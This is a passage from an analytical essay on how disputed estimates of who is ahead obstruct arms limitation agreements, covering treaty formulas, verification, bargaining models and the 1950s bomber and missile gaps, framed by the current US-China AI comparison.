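# Disputed assessments of who is ahead as an obstacle to arms limitation agreements

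## What an agreement needs to know about each side's strength

An arms limitation agreement is a promise between rival states to hold or cut back some part of their military strength, such as battleships, missile launchers or troops in a given region. Such agreements often start from a figure for what each side has now, and people often dispute that figure. A current example is the competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence. In May 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the best Chinese model it had tested about eight months behind the American frontier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's institute for human-centered AI, called the gap between the two countries' models effectively closed. Negotiators who wanted to set how much of anything each country may have would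 need to choose between these judgements or find a rule that works under both.

The classic case for arms limitation agreements comes from a 1961 book by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, quoted by Smith and Hall (2002) in *Milestones in Strategic Arms Control, 1945–2000*. It holds that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, keeping down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) reports the opposing view that these agreements do little to restrain America's adversaries and too much to restrain America. It is hard to take either side without an estimate of the rival's forces. A limit of 1,000 missiles looks like a concession if the rival has 900, since he may build another 100, but if he has 1,500, he must destroy a third of them.

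The *balance* is how the strength of two rivals actually compares at a given time, on a stated measure, whether or not anyone knows it. An *estimate* is a judgement of a rival's present or future strength made from incomplete evidence. For example, satellite photographs may show how many missile silos a country has dug, but analysts have to infer how accurate the missiles are and how many there will be in five years.

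A *gap claim* is a public claim that one side is, or soon will be, ahead by a stated amount. Famous examples are the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, both supposed Soviet leads. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published in July in response to the Chinese model Kimi K3, is also a gap claim, since it puts the gap at zero. Gap claims are usually based on some evidence, but they are repeated without its qualifications. Soon after that headline, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government test, placed the same model significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. The two do not strictly contradict each other, because the test covered only cyber tasks and the headline was about AI in general.

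Finally, the *baseline* is the starting quantity from which an agreement's limits or cuts are calculated. Unlike the balance, it is chosen jointly by the parties, who can take it from an estimate, each other's declarations or an older treaty. It may not match any figure their own analysts believe.

Whether an estimate is wrong is also a separate question from whether it is disputed. Suppose a country has 60 bombers, but its rival's analysts, generals and politicians all believe it has 80. If the country likes to look strong and doesn't correct them, the two governments could sign a treaty that uses the figure 80. Now suppose the analysts correctly say 60, while the air force insists on 90. The dispute makes negotiation difficult even though the government has the right number. In hindsight, people tend to confuse these cases. Evidence that a famous estimate was wrong does not by itself show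 that it prevented an agreement.

### Four formulas

How much a disputed number matters depends on how the agreement uses it. Suppose power A has 100 missiles, power B has 60, and, for now, everyone accepts both figures.

Under a *freeze*, neither side may go above what it has on a set date, so A stays at 100 or below and B at 60 or below. The American-Soviet interim agreement in *1972 SALT I* (1972) worked this way. The parties agreed not to start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, and to limit submarine missile launchers to the number operational and under construction on the day of signature, apart from permitted replacements for older launchers. A freeze is simple to state, and it preserves whatever lead exists. By 1972 the Soviet Union had passed the United States in land-based intercontinental missiles, as the Center for Arms Control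 and Non-Proliferation points out, and the agreement was to hold the levels for five years.

A *ratio formula* fixes one side's permitted amount as a proportion of the other's. A and B now stand at 5 to 3, so if they keep that ratio and A comes down to 80 missiles, B must come down to 48. The model is the Washington naval conference of 1921, where US President Warren Harding and his Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the main naval powers start from their existing strength, including the work already done on unfinished ships (Harding and Hughes 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*). The resulting ratio for the United States, Britain and Japan was 5:5:3. Parties can also bargain over a ratio directly. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Japanese planners demanded at least 70 percent of American strength, American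 planners insisted on 60, and Japan gave way in return for concessions elsewhere. With A at 80 missiles, that difference of ten percentage points would amount to eight missiles for B.

A *common ceiling* is one maximum that applies to both sides, whatever each has now. If A has 100 missiles and B has 60, a ceiling of 70 requires A to scrap 30 and allows B to build ten. The side with fewer weapons therefore tends to prefer this formula. In the talks on troops in Central Europe that opened in Vienna in 1973, NATO wanted a common ceiling. The Warsaw Pact, which by NATO's count had the larger army there, wanted equal percentage cuts.

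That last idea is the *proportional cut*, a reduction by the same percentage on both sides. A 25 percent cut leaves A with 75 missiles and B with 45. A's lead shrinks from 40 to 30, but the ratio is still 5 to 3. President Hoover proposed a plan of this sort in 1932, which his ambassador read out at the Geneva disarmament conference. The plan was to reduce the world's arms by nearly one-third while broadly preserving the relative strength of the nations (Gibson, 1932, *Declaration by Mr. Gibson (United States of America)*).

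The naval part of Hoover's plan shows how artificial a baseline can be. Hoover proposed to cut battleships by a third and cruisers by a quarter, counting from the tonnage that earlier treaties allowed rather than from the ships afloat. For cruisers, both the United States and Britain would start from Britain's treaty figure of 339,000 tons. France and Italy had no treaty figure for cruisers, so the plan suggested calculating one as though they had joined the treaty that limited them. Real proposals also mix formulas freely, and this one combined a one-third cut in submarines with a common ceiling of 35,000 tons for every nation.

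Suppose the two sides now disagree about how many missiles B has. B declares 60, but A's government believes the number is 80. Neither side disputes that A has 100. The table shows B's position under each figure, with separate entries for a ratio derived from present holdings and a ratio of 5 to 3 that the parties simply bargain for.

| Formula | A's limit | B's limit if B has 60 | B's limit if B has 80 | What B must do if it has 60 | What B must do if it has 80 |
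|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 | 60 | 80 | Stop building | Stop building |
| Proportional cut of 25% | 75 | 45 | 60 | Cut 15 | Cut 20 |
| Ratio from present holdings, A at 80 | 80 | 48 | 64 | Cut 12 | Cut 16 |
| Ratio bargained at 5 to 3, A at 80 | 80 | 48 | 48 | Cut 12 | Cut 32 |
| Common ceiling of 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | May add 10 | Cut 10 |

In the top three rows, B's limit depends on the count. The dispute over 20 missiles becomes a dispute over 20, 15 or 16 permitted missiles, depending on the row, and the parties can't write down a number until they settle it. They could write a freeze in words, as a ban on new construction, but they would still disagree about how many missiles it let B keep. In the bottom two rows, the limit is the same whatever the count, and the parties need the baseline only to know who must cut and by how much.

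That second problem is milder but still matters. Under the common ceiling, A gives up 30 missiles in either case. If B has 80, it scraps ten in return, and if B has 60, it only promises to build no more than ten more. A cautious politician in A might want to know which it is before voting. The ratio formula raises a further problem if the treaty sets no total for A and allows B three-fifths of whatever A has. B's limit then depends on an accurate count of A's missiles, so a dispute over A's missiles, rather than B's, will obstruct the agreement.

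### Three kinds of dispute

Two sides can agree that a weapon exists and still disagree about how much of it to count in the baseline. This happened within days of the opening of the Washington conference, over a single Japanese battleship, the *Mutsu*. The American plan would have scrapped it as a ship that was launched but not finished. Japanese newspapers replied that it was already in commission. The Australian Press Association's November 1921 dispatch *Reduction Controversy* explains that the difference mattered because the ratio was based on existing strength, and a half-completed ship counted as half a ship.

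Another kind of dispute occurs within one government, when its intelligence agencies, armed services and legislators read the same evidence about the rival and reach different totals. The bomber and missile gaps divided Washington in this way, as did the "window of vulnerability" of the late 1970s, a predicted period in which a Soviet first strike could destroy most of America's land-based missiles. The rival can do little to settle such a dispute because, although it may know the true figure, the doubters will not accept its word. The disagreement between CAISI and Stanford HAI is not yet quite of this kind, since only CAISI is part of the government. It would become so if officials or members of Congress began citing the two figures against each other.

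The remaining kind concerns the *unit of comparison*, the measure used to count unlike weapons or chips together. Hughes proposed measuring navies by the tonnage of their capital ships, the largest class of warship. Admiral Kato, for Japan, accepted the American plan in principle, but The Spectator (1921) noted that he would suggest changes "with regard to tonnage as a measure of naval strength." Better counting cannot settle a disagreement about the unit. Two governments may agree on the tonnage of every ship in both fleets and still disagree about which fleet is stronger, because one of them thinks that speed, guns or distance from home should count.

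James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that it is harder to tell who is ahead in AI than in earlier arms races. Then, he says, one could count battleships or missiles, whereas AI offers so many statistics, and so little agreement on which of them matter, that a selective choice can support any story. He seems right about AI. CAISI expressed the gap in months and Stanford HAI expressed it as a percentage difference in scores on a public ranking, and there is no way to convert one into the other. But he overstates how easy the earlier comparisons were, as Kato's reservation suggests. Lewis partly concedes this, granting that a count of weapons does not show whether anyone can use them effectively. A safer claim is that negotiators had a few obvious units to argue over when the weapons were ships and missiles, and do not yet have such units for AI.

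### Counting the other side, and approving the result

States have three main ways to count each other's forces. *National technical means* are satellites and other remote sensors that a state uses to check on another without entering it. In a *data exchange*, each side formally declares what it holds. In an *on-site inspection*, one side's officials visit the other's bases and compare what they find with the declaration. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, describe how the American-Soviet treaties relied on satellites at first and added data exchanges and inspections later. With no outside body to rule on compliance, each government analyses the data and decides for itself whether the other has complied. Podvig and Woolf say this is almost always a matter of judgement.

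The baseline is harder to settle because these methods do not all become available at the same time. A state runs its satellites with or without a treaty, as Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains, but inspections take place only under one. Two rivals negotiating their first agreement must therefore settle the baseline when they know least about each other. Settling it is easier in later agreements. The teams that negotiated the New START treaty of 2010, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026, included people who had served as inspectors under its predecessor. In New START's first eleven months, the two governments exchanged more than 1,700 notifications, and the United States carried out 16 inspections in Russia while Russia carried out 17 in the United States.

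Verifying a treaty takes less knowledge than judging which side is stronger. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes the information needed for verification from the information wanted for intelligence. If a treaty limits launchers, an inspector needs to count them. An analyst comparing the two sides' strength also has to know what the missiles can do, and the treaty may not provide that information.

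The agreement then needs approval at home. In the United States, the President can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. In Russia, the parliament must approve it. Podvig and Woolf list two American treaties with Moscow, SALT II of 1979 and START II of 1993, that the two sides signed but never brought into force. New START passed the Senate by 71 votes to 26. If seven of those 71 senators had voted the other way, it would have failed, even though the two governments had already agreed on every number in it.

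## Why a disputed balance can prevent an agreement

People often blame a failed negotiation on a disputed balance without saying how the one leads to the other. Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. The formula needs a starting number.
2. The two sides, or factions within one of them, believe different numbers.
3. They have no cheap way to find out which number is right.
4. Whoever has to approve the deal insists that it be fair on the number they themselves believe.

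Therefore no formula satisfies everyone whose consent the deal needs.

Each of these premises is false in some cases. Negotiators can most easily avoid the need for a starting number, because a common ceiling sets the same limits whichever count is used, and some agreements have no baseline at all. But avoiding it on paper may not be enough, as an example shows.

### One treaty on two counts

Suppose A has 100 missiles and believes B has 150, but B says it has 100. The negotiators consider either a common ceiling of 90 or a 10 percent cut for each side.

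| Formula | If B has 100, as B says | If B has 150, as A believes |
|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling of 90 | A cuts 10 and B cuts 10. Both end at 90. | A cuts 10 and B cuts 60. Both end at 90. |
| Cut of 10% | A cuts 10 and B cuts 10. Both end at 90. | A cuts 10 and B cuts 15. A ends at 90 and B at 135. |

The two formulas give the same result by B's count. By A's count, the percentage cut leaves A with 45 fewer missiles than B, and A's legislature would presumably reject it. The ceiling looks fair by either count, so it seems A and B can sign it without agreeing on how many missiles B has.

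After the treaty is signed, B scraps ten missiles and reports that it has reached 90. A's analysts, who had estimated 150, now think B has 140 and is hiding 50 of them, which would mean B has violated the treaty from the start. A's legislators can foresee this before they vote, and some of them will ask to see B destroy 60 missiles. If B really has only 100, that would leave it with 40 against A's 90, so it will refuse. A common ceiling therefore keeps the disputed count out of the treaty's text, but A still needs a count to judge whether B has complied. The Vienna negotiators had a problem of this kind, because NATO counted more Warsaw Pact troops than the Pact declared.

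### Why the numbers differ

*Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), gives three possible reasons why both sides can expect to win a war. These may also explain how two competent governments could differ by 50 missiles in their assessments. Leaders may get carried away, for instance by the belief that their own soldiers are braver. Analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions because war is complicated. Or each side may have secrets. Fearon considers only secrets a fully rational explanation because he follows the game theorist John Harsanyi in holding that rational agents with the same information should reach the same beliefs.

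Secrecy can explain why two governments disagree about who is ahead, since B knows how many missiles it has built and A doesn't. It explains much less about a dispute within one government, where the air force and the intelligence agency can often read the same reports. Complexity and bias are more likely causes there, and an air force that wants more bombers also has something to gain from a high estimate of the enemy's. Inspections can uncover secrets, but they may do little to settle a dispute between factions that interpret the same evidence differently. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, by Downs, Rocke and Siverson, accordingly lists problems of interpretation separately from imperfect intelligence among the sources of uncertainty in arms races.

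States also create some of the uncertainty on purpose. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, model two states that start with no secrets from each other and then invest in their armed forces before they bargain. In the model, each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain of its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. If the model is right, rivals will tend to dispute the balance however good their intelligence services are.

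### Why they don't simply check

B could end the argument by letting A's inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state's military build-up is not inherently hard to observe, because the state can open its territory to the other side. Fear of secret cheating therefore cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare. Something must stop states from allowing the inspections that would remove the fear.

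Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who visits a base to look for banned missiles also sees how to attack the base. When state A monitors state B, a deal therefore needs enough monitoring to deter B from cheating, but not so much that A would rather exploit what it learns, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the *transparency–security trade-off*.

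A simplified version of their model shows how it works. Suppose B is tempted to arm in secret. In any one period the attempt succeeds with probability λ, and if it fails, A detects it with probability τ. A success becomes obvious at once, so A finds out and withdraws the benefits of the deal with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). Leaving aside a discount for delay, A can keep B honest if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

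S is the value the deal creates, which is the most A can offer B for complying. G is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught, and k is the cost of trying. Let S be 10, G 50, λ 0.1 and k 1. The right side is then 4, and A must detect at least a third of the failed attempts. If any inspections that could detect more than a quarter of them would also show A how to destroy B's forces, no level of inspection is both sufficient for A and safe for B, and there is no deal. If inspections endangered B only when they could detect more than half of the failed attempts, any detection rate between a third and a half would work.

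This model covers the detection of new weapons, which is easier than establishing how many each side already has. A only has to notice new construction to police a freeze, but to check the starting figure for a 10 percent cut, it has to find everything B already has, and that is likely to require more revealing inspections.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. They could count warships without inspectors, and the British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that "there can be no real doubt as to the facts in such matters." Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they could reveal that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. France might then stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

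The trade-off is not always fixed, however. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept the same terms because Soviet inspectors would learn too much about American technology. Negotiators later found a narrower arrangement for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Americans would monitor one production facility with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

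This evidence suggests that inspection carries significant security risks. It shows less clearly how often the trade-off decided the outcome, because a government can worry about spies in a negotiation that would have failed anyway.

Other models suggest that B might refuse even a perfect inspection that cost almost nothing. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström 2008) considers a small power that may have acquired advanced weapons and a big power that may attack it. Some types of big power will attack only if they discover that the small power is unarmed, so an unarmed small power prefers to leave them in doubt. An armed one may keep quiet too, because the big power might take an announcement as a sign of a reckless regime and attack. The model has an equilibrium in which the small power never reveals whether it is armed.

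Doubt about a state's strength can even reduce the number of weapons. A small power that is safe because others are unsure about it has less reason to pay for real weapons, and compulsory inspections would take that protection away. This applies most directly to a weak state facing a strong one, but any state that is weaker than its rival believes has a similar motive to resist inspections. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, President Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal for mutual aerial photography offered Washington an intelligence windfall when Soviet security depended on hiding how weak the country was.

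States can still reveal their strength credibly, and Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to do so without much difficulty. But Lindsey also shows, as Coe and Vaynman note, that a state may keep its strength secret even if this leads to war, because a rival who knew of it could take effective countermeasures. Revealing a weapon may take little effort but expose the state to great harm from the rival's response, so the premise holds if "cheap" covers both the effort and the harm.

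### Expecting to win the race

Two sides may also disagree about who would have the advantage without an agreement. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, an idea now known as *mutual optimism*. Fearon illustrates it with two states bargaining over $100. Either can instead fight for the whole sum, which costs each state $20. If both think the odds are even, each values fighting at $30, and both would do better with any split that gives each more than that. If each is certain of winning, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

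Smaller disagreements can leave room for a bargain. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 60 percent, each will settle for $40. A bargain becomes impossible only when the two estimates add up to more than 140 percent, because avoiding war saves $40 that the parties can share. *Arms Control as Uncertainty* (2018) argues that real negotiators usually don't know these probabilities, and that any figures they use are partly subjective.

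Models of war differ on whether both sides must be optimistic for war to break out. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, defend Blainey with a model in which one state makes a single offer to an opponent that may be strong or weak. War breaks out only when the first state is confident enough to make a low offer and the opponent is strong. Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, let either side start the war and find that the possibility of one optimistic side is enough to create a risk of war. Treaties are closer to Fey and Ramsay's model, since either side can refuse to sign.

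Fey and Ramsay also show why a sensible state might settle despite its optimism. In one of their examples, a country may have a new offensive weapon, a defence against that weapon, or neither. A country with the defence wins 17 wars in 30 on average. This is more than half only because it does well against countries with the weapon, and those countries attack in any case. An opponent willing to settle does not have the weapon, so the country with the defence has only an even chance of beating it, and war is not worth fighting. A negotiator can reason the same way about a treaty. If A thinks B has 150 missiles and B readily accepts a ceiling of 90 with good inspections, A should consider that B may never have had 150.

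The mutual optimism explanation of war can also be applied to arms races, with unrestrained building in place of war. Each side refuses limits because it expects to gain more by building than the limits would save it. Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* presents a related model, in which races arise when two states have conflicting interests and are unsure whether one of them can sustain higher military spending. A side that expects its rival to run out of money first has a reason to keep building.

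A politician who announces a missile gap usually means that their own country is behind, so the claim is pessimistic rather than optimistic. The effect of such beliefs on a freeze is easier to see if we separate who is ahead now from who is expected to gain.

Suppose states A and B each have 100 missiles and both know it. Each expects to be 40 missiles ahead of the other in five years if they sign no agreement. A freeze at 100 would keep them equal, but each will refuse unless it values the money saved and the danger avoided more than a 40-missile lead.

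In the disputed count, A has 100 missiles and believes B has 150, but B also has 100. Suppose A expects that without a deal it will have 120 and B will have 200, so that its deficit grows from 50 to 80. B expects to have only 110 while A has 140. A freeze would hold A's supposed deficit at 50 and keep B level. If each trusts the other to comply, both gain from the freeze, even though they disagree by 50 missiles about the size of B's force.

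| A thinks it is now | Without a freeze, A expects to | A's interest in a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Lose ground | Accept, to preserve its lead |
| Ahead | Gain ground | Refuse, unless the savings outweigh the gain |
| Behind | Lose ground | Accept, to stop the gap growing |
| Behind | Gain ground | Refuse, unless the savings outweigh the gain |

The same table applies to B. A freeze suits both sides when neither expects to gain much from continuing, which includes the case where each thinks the other is winning. People who say that the rival is ahead and pulling away should therefore be among the first to want a freeze. If they call for more weapons, they may think that a greater effort would reverse the trend, or that the rival would cheat. A claim that the rival is ahead is a poor guide to someone's view of a freeze unless we also know whether they hold either of these beliefs.

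An arms race can also start without anyone expecting to win it. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) describe two players who would almost certainly prefer that neither arms, but who will arm if they expect the other to. A small chance that the other is determined to arm can make a race certain. If that chance is small enough, talking can bring the probability of a race close to zero. The players need reassurance about each other's intentions, which a more accurate count of missiles would not provide.

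### Who has to be satisfied

A state that is behind and losing ground would benefit from a freeze, but a senator who insists on equality will still vote against one because it would keep the state behind. The premise about approval depends on decision-makers judging a treaty as this senator does, by whether it is fair rather than by whether it is better than no treaty.

Supporters of an arms limitation agreement can want different things from it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes agreements that aim at disarmament, stability or advantage, and argues that successful ones have served several of these purposes at once. Its example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles. A supporter who wants fewer weapons and one who wants to restrict the rival's best weapon can both support a treaty without agreeing on who is ahead. Governments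 may not need a shared idea of strategic stability either. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that such an idea was not the basis for START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, although the treaty's preamble suggests that it was.

Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic politics causes so much trouble only because the trade-off rules out the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy the hawks. That conclusion seems hasty, because inspectors can show a hawk how many missiles the rival has, but they cannot settle whether missiles are the right thing to compare or what the rival will build in ten years.

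Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty from political events such as leadership transitions or social unrest can enable arms control rather than hinder it, according to New Books Network's summary of the book.

The Senate's two-thirds rule makes a disputed balance a serious obstacle to arms limitation treaties in the United States. Even if the rest of the government accepts one estimate of who is ahead, 34 senators who believe another can defeat the treaty.

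### When a mistake helps

The political scientist Eric Grynaviski thinks that agreement about the facts can hinder cooperation, contrary to what the argument has assumed so far. Introducing his book *Constructive Illusions*, Grynaviski (2014) argues that the United States and the Soviet Union made more than 150 agreements in the 1970s without either understanding what the other wanted from them, and that they would never have chosen to cooperate if they had known.

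His example comes from the negotiations that led to the ABM Treaty. On 20 May 1971 the American and Soviet governments announced that they had broken the deadlock and would work on limits to missile defences "together with" measures on offensive weapons. The American delegation expected to negotiate the two subjects in parallel, alternating every few weeks. The Russian text used the weaker word *pri*, and the chief Soviet negotiator concluded that the defence treaty would come first, with the offensive freeze accompanying it in the final package. Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had created the ambiguity by accident. It let both governments endorse the announcement publicly, after which walking away would have embarrassed either of them.

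This is strong evidence that a misunderstanding can help talks progress. It is weaker evidence that the treaty depended on one, since negotiators who had noticed the problem in May 1971 might have found another compromise on the timetable. The case also concerns an error that neither side had noticed, whereas a disputed balance is a disagreement that everyone knows about, often because one side has put it in the newspapers. So Grynaviski gives a good reason to reject the claim that wrong beliefs prevent agreements, but not the claim that open disputes prevent them. His work does suggest that negotiators should be cautious about forcing a hidden disagreement into the open.

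A precise and trusted measure of who is ahead might make a treaty easier to write, but it could also be dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states competing to build superintelligent AI, describes the concern that players who know too much about a rival's progress will skimp on safety.

### Cause or pretext

A government that does not want a treaty can say the numbers are in doubt. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, mocks the assumption that hostile states are willing to limit weapons they consider critical to their political goals. If those states are unwilling, the dispute over numbers is irrelevant. A government may also make an offer it expects the other side to refuse. War on the Rocks notes that if Moscow rejected Open Skies, Washington could claim a propaganda victory.

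The fact that a negotiation failed during a dispute over the balance therefore does little to show that the dispute caused the failure. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that uncertainty alone cannot explain why a particular war broke out, because uncertainty is by definition compatible with both peace and war. Likewise, if states have signed agreements during similar disputes, a dispute cannot fully explain why they fail to sign one. To judge whether the dispute prevented an agreement, one needs to know what the objectors would have done if they had believed a different estimate of the balance.

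The best evidence of whether objectors really doubt the count comes from cases where the count changed. Suppose new satellite photographs show that B has 100 missiles after all. If A's objectors now support the treaty, their doubts about the count were probably genuine and important. If they immediately find another reason to oppose it, the count was probably a pretext. It also helps to know whether they opposed the treaty before the dispute began.

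An offer that does not depend on the disputed number can be just as revealing. In the example above, B says it has 100 missiles, so it should find a ceiling of 90 and a 10 percent cut equally acceptable. If both offers come with the same inspections and B accepts the cut but rejects the ceiling, it is either hiding missiles or objecting to something other than the count.

Governments can have real reasons for refusing inspections that they cannot give in public, so a refusal is not always a pretext, and private records are better evidence than speeches. Britain could hardly announce that it opposed inspections because its stores were half empty. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, after the Gulf War, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. American officials wrongly concluded that it had weapons to hide. The office that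 concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, who feared that the inspectors' findings would help the Americans to overthrow him.

Finally, some senators can oppose a treaty because of the disputed balance while others use the dispute as a pretext, so whether resolving it would save the treaty depends on how many are in each group. Suppose 25 senators would oppose any treaty and another 12 oppose this one only because they think B has 150 missiles. Together they have more than the 34 votes needed to block it, so convincing the 12 that B has fewer would save the treaty. But if 40 senators would oppose any treaty, it fails whatever the 12 believe.

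## The bomber gap and the missile gap

Twice in the second half of the 1950s, American officials, senators and journalists warned that the Soviet Union would soon lead in the weapons that could carry a nuclear bomb to the United States. The "bomber gap" lasted from about 1955 to 1958 and the "missile gap" from 1957 to 1961. Both warnings rested on forecasts that proved several times too high. In the same years the two governments negotiated about disarmament but did not agree to any limits on bombers or missiles. The disputed numbers had little to do with the proposals that failed, so these episodes are weaker evidence than they seem that a disputed balance blocks agreements.

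### Counting bombers

In 1954 American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 jet heavy bombers by the middle of 1959. This forecast turned out to be roughly right, but the air displays of 1955 made them abandon it. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* describes how observers in Moscow saw the Bison, a four-engine jet that seemed close to the American B-52, fly past in one formation after another. They thought there were at least 20 and, since no air force can put all its aircraft up at once, inferred a total of up to 40. Apparently the same ten aircraft, probably all the Bisons then in existence, had circled round and come back in a different formation. Arms Control Wonk (2012) gives a different version, in which ten bombers of two types passed the stand six times.

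Analysts got from 40 bombers to several hundred by estimating a rate of production and judging that the Soviets would keep it up. Fred Kaplan, a historian of nuclear strategy, explained at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that they calculated the rate partly from the floor space of Soviet bomber factories. CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956) estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, a turboprop heavy bomber, in January 1956, and forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. The intelligence chiefs of all the armed services endorsed the estimate.

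The analysts admitted that their evidence was incomplete, so they also considered what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They reasoned that those leaders would want to destroy America's nuclear forces and would not have enough missiles to do it before 1959, so they would build bombers. The analysts also assumed that the Soviet long-range air force would keep all its units and fill them with new aircraft. Part of the predicted bomber fleet therefore consisted of replacements for all 760 of its old piston-engine bombers, which could reach North America only on one-way missions. The analysts warned that they could not say "with confidence" that the Soviet Union would have this force in 1959.

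In July 1956 the U-2, a new American spy plane, photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. According to *Metz, France*, a web page that reproduces a CIA account of the flights, these photographs allowed the White House to refuse the Air Force more B-52s. But the CIA had to keep its source secret, so the public argument continued.

Even the secret forecasts of Soviet bomber strength came down slowly. John Eisenhower, the president's son and aide, compared two of them in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The 1957 estimate predicted 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960, and the 1958 estimate predicted 100 to 200. Between the two estimates, CIA analysts had studied the Soviet aircraft factories in detail and concluded that they could not be producing bombers at the expected rate. According to Raymond Garthoff in *Estimating Soviet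 Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the Soviets fielded at most 150 heavy bombers in this period, plus about 50 fitted out as tankers.

### Counting missiles

When the expected bombers did not appear, according to Kaplan, the analysts decided that the Soviets had switched to missiles, and they replaced their estimate of 500 bombers with one of 500 missiles. The shortfall could also have meant that Moscow wanted less than they had supposed. A switch to missiles was plausible because the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and used the same rocket in October to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

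Analysts had expected the first usable Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* records that they brought the date forward to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. In December 1957 the CIA (1957) judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs about a year after the first were usable, and 500 after two or at most three years. Nobody had seen a missile factory working at such a rate. The analysts were estimating what a determined Soviet government could do, and they thought it might already be running a crash programme.

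US intelligence agencies became less alarmed because the Soviets tested fewer missiles than expected. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, describes a panel of outside experts that had expected 30 to 40 test flights by July 1959. When the panel met that August, there had been 25. It concluded that the programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace, and the next major estimate, which the agencies approved in February 1960, lowered the forecasts for 1961. The new range ran from the output of one missile factory to the output of two. Air Force intelligence accepted that this was not a crash programme, but believed that Moscow wanted decisive superiority over the United States and would therefore build many more missiles after 1961.

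By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a range, so they printed three rival forecasts in one document, with 36 dissenting footnotes. The table compares these and other forecasts with the true numbers. It uses the declassified estimates and the figures in John Eisenhower's memorandum, Garthoff, and Parkinson and Potter.

| Weapon and date of estimate | Forecast for | Main forecast | Air Force | Army and Navy | True number |
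|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, March 1956 | mid-1959 | 700 | Agreed | Agreed | 150 at most |
| Heavy bombers and tankers, 1957 | 1960 | 400–600 | 400–600 before adding tankers | Navy 400, Army lower than the main forecast | About 200 at most |
| Heavy bombers and tankers, 1958 | 1960 | 100–200 | – | – | About 200 at most |
| ICBMs, December 1957 | mid-1961 | Up to 500 | – | – | 4 |
| ICBMs, February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end | 4 |
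| ICBMs, February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | Low end | 91 |
| ICBMs, August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| ICBMs, June 1961 | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |
| ICBMs, September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | – | – | 4 in mid-1961 |

The 1957 forecast was for missiles, but from 1960 analysts counted missiles on launchers, as the true figures do. The two sets of figures are therefore not perfectly comparable, though the difference is far too small to explain the error. Sources disagree about the handful of Soviet missiles that existed. Parkinson and Potter give four launchers by mid-1960, while the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives two deployed missiles at the end of that year. The United States had about forty ICBMs in 1961, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new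 'arms races'*, so the missile gap favoured America.

### Why the forecasts were too high

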